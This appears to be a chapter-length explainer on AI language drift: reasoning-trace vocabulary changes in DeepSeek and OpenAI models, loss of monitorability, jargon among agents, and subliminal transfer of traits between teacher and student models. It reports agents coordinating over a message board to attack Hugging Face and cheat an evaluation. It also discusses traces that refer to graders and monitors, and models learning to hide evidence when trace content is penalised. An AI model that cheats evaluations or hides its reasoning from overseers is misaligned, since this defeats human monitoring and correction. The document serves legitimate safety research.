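Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Write x for the question, z for a trace, y* for the correct answer and π for the model's probabilities. The expected reward is

the sum over all traces z of π(z | x) · π(y* | x, z).

A trace affects this sum only through the second factor, the chance that the model answers correctly after writing it. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often receive the same reward, even if one is in plain English and the other in a private shorthand.

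In the translation game, an agent could change what a word meant only if its partner learned the new meaning. A reasoning model reads its own trace, so the same network is both speaker and listener, and training adjusts both roles together. The network starts out reasoning in English because it learned to reason from human text, but the reward does not penalize it for departing from English.

Odd words can spread even if they are useless. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an algorithm that generates 16 responses to each question. Each response's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, training raises the probability of every word in a correct response with a weight of 1.73 and lowers the probability of every word in a wrong one with a weight of 0.58. An odd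 word that appears by chance in one correct trace and no wrong ones becomes more likely, although it contributed nothing. These accidents cancel out on average across many runs, but a single run can drift, much as the mean of the refitted bell curve did.

### English and Chinese in one trace

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded correct answers and the use of markers around the reasoning trace, but did not score the trace's content. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

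R1-Zero was trained with a very weak KL penalty. Its weight β was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, which divided the 10,400 training steps into 26 rounds. By the earlier result on reference resets, this in theory allows as much drift as a fixed reference with a β of about 0.00004.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then added a language consistency reward:

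words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a trace loses 0.1 points for having a tenth of its words in the wrong language, mixing languages increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model. With the reward, the model's language stayed consistent throughout training. Its mathematics scores were comparable to those of a model trained without the reward, and its coding scores were slightly lower. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as an acceptable tradeoff for text that people prefer to read.

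The formula checks a word's language but not its meaning, so an agent that wrote "punk" for "child", as one did in the translation game, would get a full score. Mixing languages may not strictly be drift, because bilingual people do it too.

### The vocabulary of o3

The reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, contain words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" where they make no apparent sense, sometimes several in a row. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces as in web text from around 2017. The odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in the researchers' tests for deceptive behaviour, so the unusual scenarios in those tests don't explain them.

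Changes in how a model uses ordinary words are less conspicuous and more troubling for anyone who reads traces. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked several words through the part of o3's training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more frequent and more often referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as whatever was grading or monitoring the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms because they look like ordinary English.

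This is semantic drift in a large model, measured at several points in training. The measurements cover one model, o3, in five test scenarios. They don't show whether the new meanings helped the model or merely spread.

The repeated nonsense words seem to have a partly different origin. Schoen has compared traces from different stages and reports that long repetitions became common mainly after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on traces for safety. Before that, the traces read more like someone's private notes.

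### A legibility study and its re-run

The main evidence of unreadable traces outside OpenAI came from Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose ran R1 on 100 GPQA questions without their multiple-choice options, took three responses to each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible the traces were. The average score was 4.30, and Jose reports that 29.4% scored above 7. Some traces were a jumble of unrelated words and fragments in several languages.

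The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected the server. Anyone can run R1, since its weights are public, and Jose had used a commercial host. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and a different host:

| Result | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
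| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5 for illegibility. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference. On questions where the original host's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. Choosing questions on which the original host did badly exaggerates that gap, but the second host also did better overall. The second host was probably running the model correctly.

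Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also said the grader sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was only hard to follow. But illegible text could still help a model more than writing nothing, even if it helped less than readable text. Jose thought the paper's tests of this question were still interesting, and that its results for Qwen models might depend less on the host.

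The correction also removes the study's evidence that DeepSeek's repairs, readable examples and a language reward, achieved little. Jose's original scores for R1-Zero and R1 were close, at 4.59 and 4.30, but R1 scored about 2.3 on a better host, and there was no equivalent re-run of R1-Zero to compare it with.

### Traces in more recent models

OpenAI's later models share some of o3's vocabulary. The evaluation organisation METR found "marinade" and "illusions" in traces from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the pieces of text in traces from GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences and were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

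In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Text can be denser without any change in meaning, as an expert's notes often are.

OpenAI reported a larger change for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. The decrease doesn't show that the wording of the traces changed, because a trace in perfect English can also leave out what matters. Strangely worded traces can still be informative. In one comparison, monitors did better with o3 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are much easier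 to read. OpenAI has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary text on unrelated subjects.

### Three theorems about drift

In October 2026, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University published *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, which gives drift an exact definition. Write h(z, y) for the probability that human language gives to the trace z and answer y for a question, and π(z, y) for the model's probability. Drift is

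KL(h ‖ π), averaged over questions.

The divergence has the same direction as in the Hanabi challenge anchor, so it grows when the model gives low probability to things people write. Nobody can calculate h, but the proofs require only that it exists.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that a reward for the answer alone permits unlimited drift. A model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, and then gives the correct answer, earns the maximum reward. If this model is mixed with the original one and its share gradually increases, the reward never falls, but the probability of every ordinary trace approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit. The theorem concerns only what the reward allows, and they point out that actual training might never produce this drift.

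Drift during supervised fine-tuning is bounded if training never makes the model fit its dataset worse. The bound depends on the dataset and the starting model. Like the reference in a KL penalty, the dataset keeps a model near human language only if the dataset itself is close to human language.

The third theorem, which has the most worrying interpretation, states that raising any cap on drift allows a higher reward. The best possible model always answers correctly, so it gives zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model allowed by a given cap raises the reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because otherwise the capped model would not have been the best. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may not be able to keep traces monitorable without losing performance.

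That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because the definition counts the trace and the answer together. The total divergence can be split into two parts:

KL(h(z, y) ‖ π(z, y)) = KL(h(z) ‖ π(z)) + average of KL(h(y | z) ‖ π(y | z)).

The first part measures drift in the traces. The second measures drift in the answers that follow them, averaged over human traces. Suppose a model writes traces exactly as people do, but people answer correctly 80% of the time after any trace and the model does so more often. If its wrong answers are spread in the same way as people's, the drift is:

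| Model's accuracy | Drift in the traces | Drift in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0 | Infinite |

A cap of 0.43 would hold this model to 99% accuracy, although nobody could tell its traces from a person's.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the extra divergence can be entirely in the answer, but they argue that this is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. A model that writes such a trace and then answers correctly must interpret the trace differently from a person.

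A model can also improve by writing the good human solutions more often, which this reply does not account for. Suppose people write a correct solution 20% of the time and a faulty one 80% of the time, and each trace determines its answer. A model that writes the correct solution 99% of the time, in people's own words, has a drift of 3.19. A model that writes half its traces as people do and half in a code nobody else can read has a drift of only 0.69. The definition therefore gives a much higher drift score to the model that is easier to read.

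The theorem shows that a model can't greatly outperform people while producing the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether readable traces reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this, and the drop in performance in DeepSeek's experiment was small.

### Small models and school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller tested whether rewarding only the answer causes more drift than imitation. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times to imitate the solutions.

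To measure readability, they cut each trace off at ten points, from its beginning to 90% of its length. Three other models then guessed the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the problem. A guess counted as a success if it matched the first model's eventual answer, even if that answer was wrong. Models from the other runs of the same kind also read each trace. The last two columns below compare readability across all the cut-off points. A negative number means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to read than those from imitation.

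| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Readability to other models | Readability to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma drifted more under reinforcement learning, but Qwen did not. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often generated new questions after giving its answer, which lowered its score. About two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that a model drifts little when training only improves skills it already has.

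The drift was mild. In a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100 with a 30% discount, one Llama model wrote that the dog cost $100, subtracted the discount, and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. In another problem, it wrote two fewer jewels than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". A person can follow both traces, but the words and symbols no longer quite match the calculations.

The traces still affected the answers. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem usually lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.3 to 0.9.

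Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also had trouble reading each other's reasoning traces, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign that each run had drifted differently. This resembles the low cross-play scores of separately trained game-playing agents. But the readability gap was smaller between sibling runs than between those runs and the outside models, so some of the drift may have been shared. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave much the same pattern.

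A wordy trace in plain English can score badly on this measure if it reaches the important calculation late. Imitation also taught the models the concise style of the written solutions, which probably made their answers easier to guess. Because only one model, Qwen, did not drift, the experiment can't separate the effect of a familiar task from Qwen's other peculiarities.

### Is drift the default?

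In 2026, Schoen argued in online discussions that the meanings of words in traces will shift under this kind of training unless a developer intervenes. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn and nostalgebraist argued that o3 is an outlier, and that its starting point and faults in its training could explain its strange language. Neither side predicts that models will invent a whole new language or thinks that traces naturally come out as polished English.

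Schoen's main evidence is the change in o3's terms before safety training. DeepSeek's need to repair R1-Zero supports the same conclusion. Schoen gives little weight to readable traces from other companies, because outsiders rarely know whether those companies trained the traces to be readable. Anthropic, for example, trained some earlier models' traces directly, and accidentally let the system that graded several later models see their traces in some training episodes. Schoen also thinks cheap measures could probably prevent the shift without much loss of performance, but doubts that companies will be disciplined enough to use them. After the re-run, Jose thought Schoen's argument still held up without the contaminated results.

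In nostalgebraist's experience, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families are far closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. This counts against the view that such training naturally produces strange language, since some other company should then have arrived at it by following a simple recipe. OpenAI's later models are not independent cases if they inherited their vocabulary from o3.

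The shorthand in other models may also come from human writing. 1a3orn studied traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, which become terser as they get longer, dropping verbs and shortening "dog" to "Dg". Such abbreviations can lengthen a trace, which is evidence against the model having invented them to avoid DeepSeek's penalty on long traces. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two. In one passage, restoring the full words reduced the count from 92 tokens to 89. Some Chinese phrases contained a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. The model was apparently imitating hurried human notes.

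This is good evidence against an efficient new code, but not against drift in meaning. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders", and a model can change what its words refer to while still writing normal sentences.

Nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view risks being impossible to test, because unreadable traces support it while readable ones can be attributed to hidden training. Known training on traces does not always make them more readable, since safety fine-tuning increased o3's repetitions. Schoen replies that fine-tuning on examples can have different effects from rewarding friendly, readable traces.

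Some observations would separate the views:

- **Several starting points:** Researchers could train different models for correct answers, with no reward or penalty on the trace, and track what recurring terms refer to. Schoen's view predicts shifts in meaning from nearly every starting point. The alternative predicts that they will depend heavily on the starting model and details of the training.
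- **Full training records:** A heavily trained model whose terms kept their meanings, and whose developer could show that nothing had acted on its traces, would count strongly against drift as the default.
- **Translation into plain English:** If a model does equally well after someone replaces its odd terms with ordinary ones, it didn't need the odd terms. Schoen and the others could still disagree about how often such terms arise.

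Sullivan and Koller's experiments come closest to the first of these, and their results partly support both sides. Two models drifted without any pressure on their traces, but the third, which started out better at the task, did not. Sullivan and Koller measured readability rather than the meanings of particular words, and their models were tiny compared with those in the dispute.

The evidence so far shows that drift in meaning can happen in a leading model without safety training causing it, but not how common this is. A developer could find out for its own models by checking recurring terms at each stage of training, as OpenAI did for o3.

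### Correcting a trace, and passing it on

DeepSeek returned to the base model instead of repairing R1-Zero. It trained the base model on readable examples before starting reinforcement learning, the order that worked best in the language games of Lowe and colleagues. Creating all the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 processor hours DeepSeek reports for the project, not counting human work.

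The smaller model in DeepSeek's test had learned from the same readable initial examples as R1, but without the consistency reward it mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek again saw mixed languages in R1's final stage of training and kept the reward there too. As with the anchored Hanabi players, the human convention survived because training kept supporting it while the model learned to earn reward.

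If a reward penalises reasoning traces that reveal bad behaviour, a model may learn to hide the evidence while behaving as before. A reward for keeping the trace in one language is less risky because it doesn't depend on the trace's content, but for the same reason it can't correct a word whose meaning has changed.

Odd wording can also spread to later models, because developers often begin training a new reasoning model on traces from an older one. 1a3orn suspects this is how o3's vocabulary reached the GPT-5 models, though a shared base model could also explain it. Traces written in ordinary English could pass on ordinary English in the same way.

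One proposal is to filter old traces for readability before a new model learns from them. A filter based on a list of strange words would catch "marinade" but not "watchers". Filtering may also leave very few traces. If one word in a thousand is odd, and odd words occur independently, only about 0.7% of 5,000-word traces will contain none. Rewriting the traces would keep more of them, but the rewriter has to understand what each odd term meant.

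Nobody seems to have measured how many readable traces it would take to restore ordinary usage in a model like o3 after it has drifted. A fair test would have to continue reinforcement learning afterwards, since R1's smaller relative started out readable and still drifted. It would also have to check what the words refer to, because a model could stop using conspicuously odd words but still use ordinary ones with private meanings.

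## Shared jargon among AI agents in use

Many deployed models now spend much of their time working with other models as agents that share tasks, files and message boards. Reasoning models changed their wording during training, but agents can also settle on private terms while they work, with no change to their weights.

### A naming game for language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a game. Two agents, picked at random, each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games, with both players' choices and the result. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group, and no reward depends on the group agreeing.

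The groups agreed anyway. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one took over. For three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", because individual agents strongly preferred it. When agents could choose from only ten letters, not including "A", single agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

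A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of trials. When it had played Q and then M, again without a match, it chose Q next in only 45%. By the third game, M's overall share was 56%. Agents then encountered M more often, matched on it more often and kept using it. A developer who tested one agent with no history would not have detected this bias.

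The researchers also planted agents in groups that had already agreed on a letter, and these agents always used the other one. The share of planted agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. A letter that groups rarely chose by themselves was easier to overturn, and Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on such a letter abandoned it without any planted agents.

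The agreed letter existed only in the agents' records of recent games, so erasing those records would remove it. But the lopsided reaction to past failures is in the model's weights, so a Llama 3.1 group that started over would probably settle on M again.

### Emergence's simulated towns

Emergence, a company that develops AI agents, built a simulated world to study them for weeks at a time. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests are too short to reveal how agents' behaviour drifts. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the second run put 80 agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed them. The agents kept memories, voted, earned money and had reputations to protect.

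Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, gives two examples of expressions that spread among agents even though nobody told them to invent any or rewarded them for it. Agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands", and in another "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. Agents soon used these phrases without explaining them.

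Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that people could not understand up to half of the agents' messages. That figure depends a good deal on what the reader already knows. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which sounds like nonsense to anyone who hasn't learned the term. It means that the paper survived three independent reviews and improved with each. Baronchelli sorts the odd messages into compressed text, shared metaphors and technical jargon with no clear referent. A glossary would help with the first two, but not with jargon that has no clear referent. Baronchelli adds that the agents have not been shown to invent a wholly new language or to hide their conversations deliberately.

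Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) describes the agents as using familiar words in very unfamiliar ways. Downes (2026), a short commentary on the article, reports that linguists studied the exchanges and that agents adopted less slang where different models took part, possibly because models have different favourites, as they did in the naming game, so a mixed group has less shared preference for any one phrase. But Emergence ran each town only once, and only one was mixed, so the difference could be due to chance. In September 2026, SmarterArticles noted that Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, which outsiders would need to check its analysis.

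### Names for tools, plans and commands

*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracked newly coined names across about 2.6 million messages in eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Those that did spread mostly among agents close to the coiner, and in the towns and on the social network, shorter names were more likely to catch on. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed.

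In follow-up experiments, agents had to label objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. This is good evidence that the labels are conventions in Lewis's sense, since another population's labels would have worked just as well.

Shared terms can also help agents do something nobody authorised. Baronchelli recounts an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood into agents that found a shared message board while OpenAI was evaluating them. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to work as commands, and some agents began signing messages cryptographically after meeting impersonators. Among other projects, the agents used the board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat an evaluation. The shared terms made the attack easier to coordinate, though they did not cause it. They were also ordinary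 English words, so agents can behave unacceptably even when people can read their language.

Agents can move much further from English than "cold hands" when their communication is limited. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave agents an emergency-response task in which each knew different facts and they had a limited communication budget. When they could review what had gone wrong, sufficiently capable models built new, non-English languages with productive rules of grammar. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to invent one. But the task was designed so that English would use up much of the budget. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) names Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby as the project's leaders.

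### Why model prose has become harder to read

People who use coding agents often complain about the agents' prose even when no other agent is involved. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier reading experiments had linked to difficulty:

| Feature | Example from a model |
|---|---|
| Noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" |
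| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "summer park district classes" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" |
| Rare word sequence | "verified red" |

The researchers collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, with another model playing the user. They compared these with human text, using film and television subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and well-marked school essays for the essays.

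All nine leading or near-leading models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. Most also put more distance between grammatically linked words, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, used more relative clauses without "that". The comparisons are rough because film characters and chatbots talk about different things.

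The researchers therefore also translated each model sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer, which suggests that the models had used them when a plainer wording was available. However, machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones in human writing too, so some of this drop is not evidence about models in particular. Comparisons between versions of one model are stronger evidence, and in the Olmo family the effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the version trained to reason.

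The newest models are not always the worst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and eight of those differences exceeded the margin of error. These counts don't measure how long people take to read the text or how much they misunderstand. A reading test would show whether the differences matter in practice.

### A small reward for brevity

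Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours dense wording, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow them. To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, one usually a little shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". People use both, depending on the context.

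With no length penalty and no human anchor, some runs ended up always using the short form and others never using it. Both wordings earned the same reward, so chance determined which one a run settled on, as in a signalling game. With any length penalty, every unanchored run came to use the short form almost every time. A KL penalty made the shift more gradual.

The formula from the opening section explains the difference. Suppose a model starts out using each form half the time, and the short one gets 0.05 more reward. With the researchers' KL weight of 0.04, the ideal solution uses the short form 78% of the time, and with no KL penalty, it uses the short form every time.

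The habit also spread to expressions that were not in the training, such as "sure that" and "so that". The researchers tested four unrelated constructions and found a shift in only one, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can make a model's grammar less human, but the researchers could not observe how the leading models were trained, so they could not establish whether this pressure produced those models' style.

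### "Claudish" and the spread of "seam"

"Claudish" is a nickname for the clipped English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and similar tools. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as typical expressions. Both come from existing technical fields, but the agents use them in very short statements about fairly complicated relationships. Readers used to the style can follow it quickly, while others have to keep asking for a simpler explanation.

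Claudish may plausibly come from training agents to work with each other, because another copy of the model would have little trouble with the jargon. But Clark and colleagues produced a preference for shorter wording with only one model and a length penalty, so a second agent isn't necessary. Only a developer with the training records could tell which explanation applies to Claude.

Another favourite is "seam", for a place where two parts of a program meet. In *Linguistic drift at the frontier*, Michael Pfaffenberger, an engineer at the software company Pydantic, counted the word in GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). It appeared in 8,149 pull requests from 2025 and 685,143 from the first eight months of 2026. Michael Feathers had already used the term in a 2004 book on old software.

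These are raw counts, so they partly reflect growth in the number and length of pull requests, though that could hardly account for an 84-fold increase. They also include every sense of the word. A comparison within 2026 is more informative. The name "Claude Code" appeared in 45% of the pull requests that mentioned "seam" but in only 12.5% of all pull requests, so pull requests that named Claude Code were nearly six times as likely as others to contain the word. OpenAI's Codex was also overrepresented, by a factor of three. This does not show that Claude wrote the word in any given case, and agents may simply write longer descriptions, which are more likely to contain any particular word.

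Pfaffenberger traces the rise to Claude Opus 4.6 because the weekly counts stepped up after its release and again after later Claude models. The timing fits, but more people were also adopting coding agents in those months.

### What a fresh start removes

An agent's context is everything it reads before it writes, including earlier messages, saved notes and files. Jargon that exists only in the context disappears when the agent restarts without that material, while a habit in the model's weights returns in every new conversation until the developer retrains the model.

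AI agents may keep using shared jargon even after their conversations are cleared. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) studies MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than 170,000 registered members. The agents' weights are frozen, and they keep no lasting memory of what they did on the site. Even so, "crustafarian", a follower of a religion that agents founded there, spread to over 80 communities, and more than 521 agents adopted it. Agents presumably picked up the word from earlier posts, which would remain on the site even if every agent were restarted.

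"Seam" can spread in the same way. Pfaffenberger found that models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also used the word after reading code in which Claude had used it heavily. A developer could test whether the word comes from existing files or from the model itself by giving each model an empty project. If the word still appears, deleting it from old files won't be enough to stop it.

The difficult features that Clark and colleagues found cannot have come only from accumulated jargon, because every conversation and essay started fresh. But the essays, each written in a single reply, changed less in translation than the conversations and coding sessions. The researchers suggest that long exchanges may encourage further compression, though the formality of a school essay could also explain the difference.

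The easiest remedy for a user is to tell the agent to write plain English, but none of these studies measured how well that works. In the coding sessions, the simulated user was told to ask for explanations "in plain terms", and the replies still contained many difficult features, but the researchers did not compare replies before and after such requests. In the Waterloo account, users asked repeatedly, which suggests that the effect may not last. A proper test would give people the same agent's reports with and without the instruction, check what they understood, and repeat the check late in a long session.

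Pfaffenberger built a tool that flags text containing too many words typical of recent AI-assisted projects and has another model rewrite it. In a test on project descriptions, it flagged 75% of the recent ones and 6% of the older ones. Pfaffenberger does not yet know whether the rewriting helps. The rewriter is also a language model, so it may overuse the same words.

### When people pick up the words

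People learn from what they read, and more and more of it comes from models. In a 2026 review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. Speech is better evidence than writing here, because a chatbot may have produced some of the writing. A Cornell study reported by Fortune (2025) found that AI may be making the writing of Indian English speakers sound more American.

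Some people shift away from the models' style rather than towards it. One person interviewed in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) now avoids em dashes for fear that readers will think a machine wrote the text.

Both kinds of change make drift harder to measure. Suppose a model uses a word ten times as often as people did before chatbots. If people then triple their own use, comparing the model with current speech gives a ratio of only about three, although the model has not changed. If human raters have also come to like the word, they will reward it in their feedback, and a human anchor trained on their recent writing will help keep the model using it.

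Developers can avoid this by measuring models against a fixed set of human text and ratings from before chatbots, though this method will also count as drift any words that people have since coined on their own.

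## Traits inherited from a teacher model, and attempts to train them out

A developer can search a project's files for "seam" to see how far the word has spread, but other habits pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A common example is a preference for owls. This preference is not a convention, because it solves no coordination problem, but it is easy to measure. Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way.

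### Numbers that carry a preference

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give the usual procedure:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves owls.
2. Give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask for up to ten more.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
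4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining requests and replies, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls, and it may also mention them in answers to everyday questions.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named cats 3% of the time. A student trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that restricts how the weights can change, named cats 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that unrestricted training can also pass on the trait but needs far more sequences, which contradicts the earlier claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the whole effect was a by-product of such adapters. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So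 Much Data* (2026) reports that even with adapters, demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

Reasoning traces can carry a preference too. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that favored a particular animal solve school mathematics problems, then removed wrong solutions and any that mentioned the animal. Across five small open models, training on the remaining solutions raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The rise was 13.3 points for Gemma but about one point or less for the other four.

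Harmful behaviour can pass to students more strongly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 trained on bad medical or sports answers. They gave fluent but harmful, false or unhelpful answers to 83.3% of test prompts. The researchers then had them answer harmless prompts and used another model to filter out any bad answers. Students trained on the remaining answers misbehaved on 57.6% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The filter may have missed subtle hints of the bad behaviour, but students trained only on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems, which leave little room for such hints, still misbehaved 25.6% of the time.

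A student can inherit a teacher's trait even when the teacher didn't write the training text. Developers often train a student to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. Askin and colleagues did this with the reference solutions that came with the mathematics problems, and the students still misbehaved on 21.8% of prompts. Checking the training text would not have prevented this, because the trait came from the teacher's probabilities.

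### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Write J for the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the outputs the student will copy. The teacher's outputs then change by JΔ. If the student takes one step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

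Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the copied outputs reflect the teacher's change at all. The teacher's own step improved its performance on the trait, so a small enough student step in a similar direction does too.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output for numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and is trained only on the number output. Gradient descent matches that output by raising both weights by 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's increase in liking for owls. A model with a different starting point may use its weights differently. If its number output were b − a, copying the same teacher would lower a by 0.5 and make it like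 owls less.

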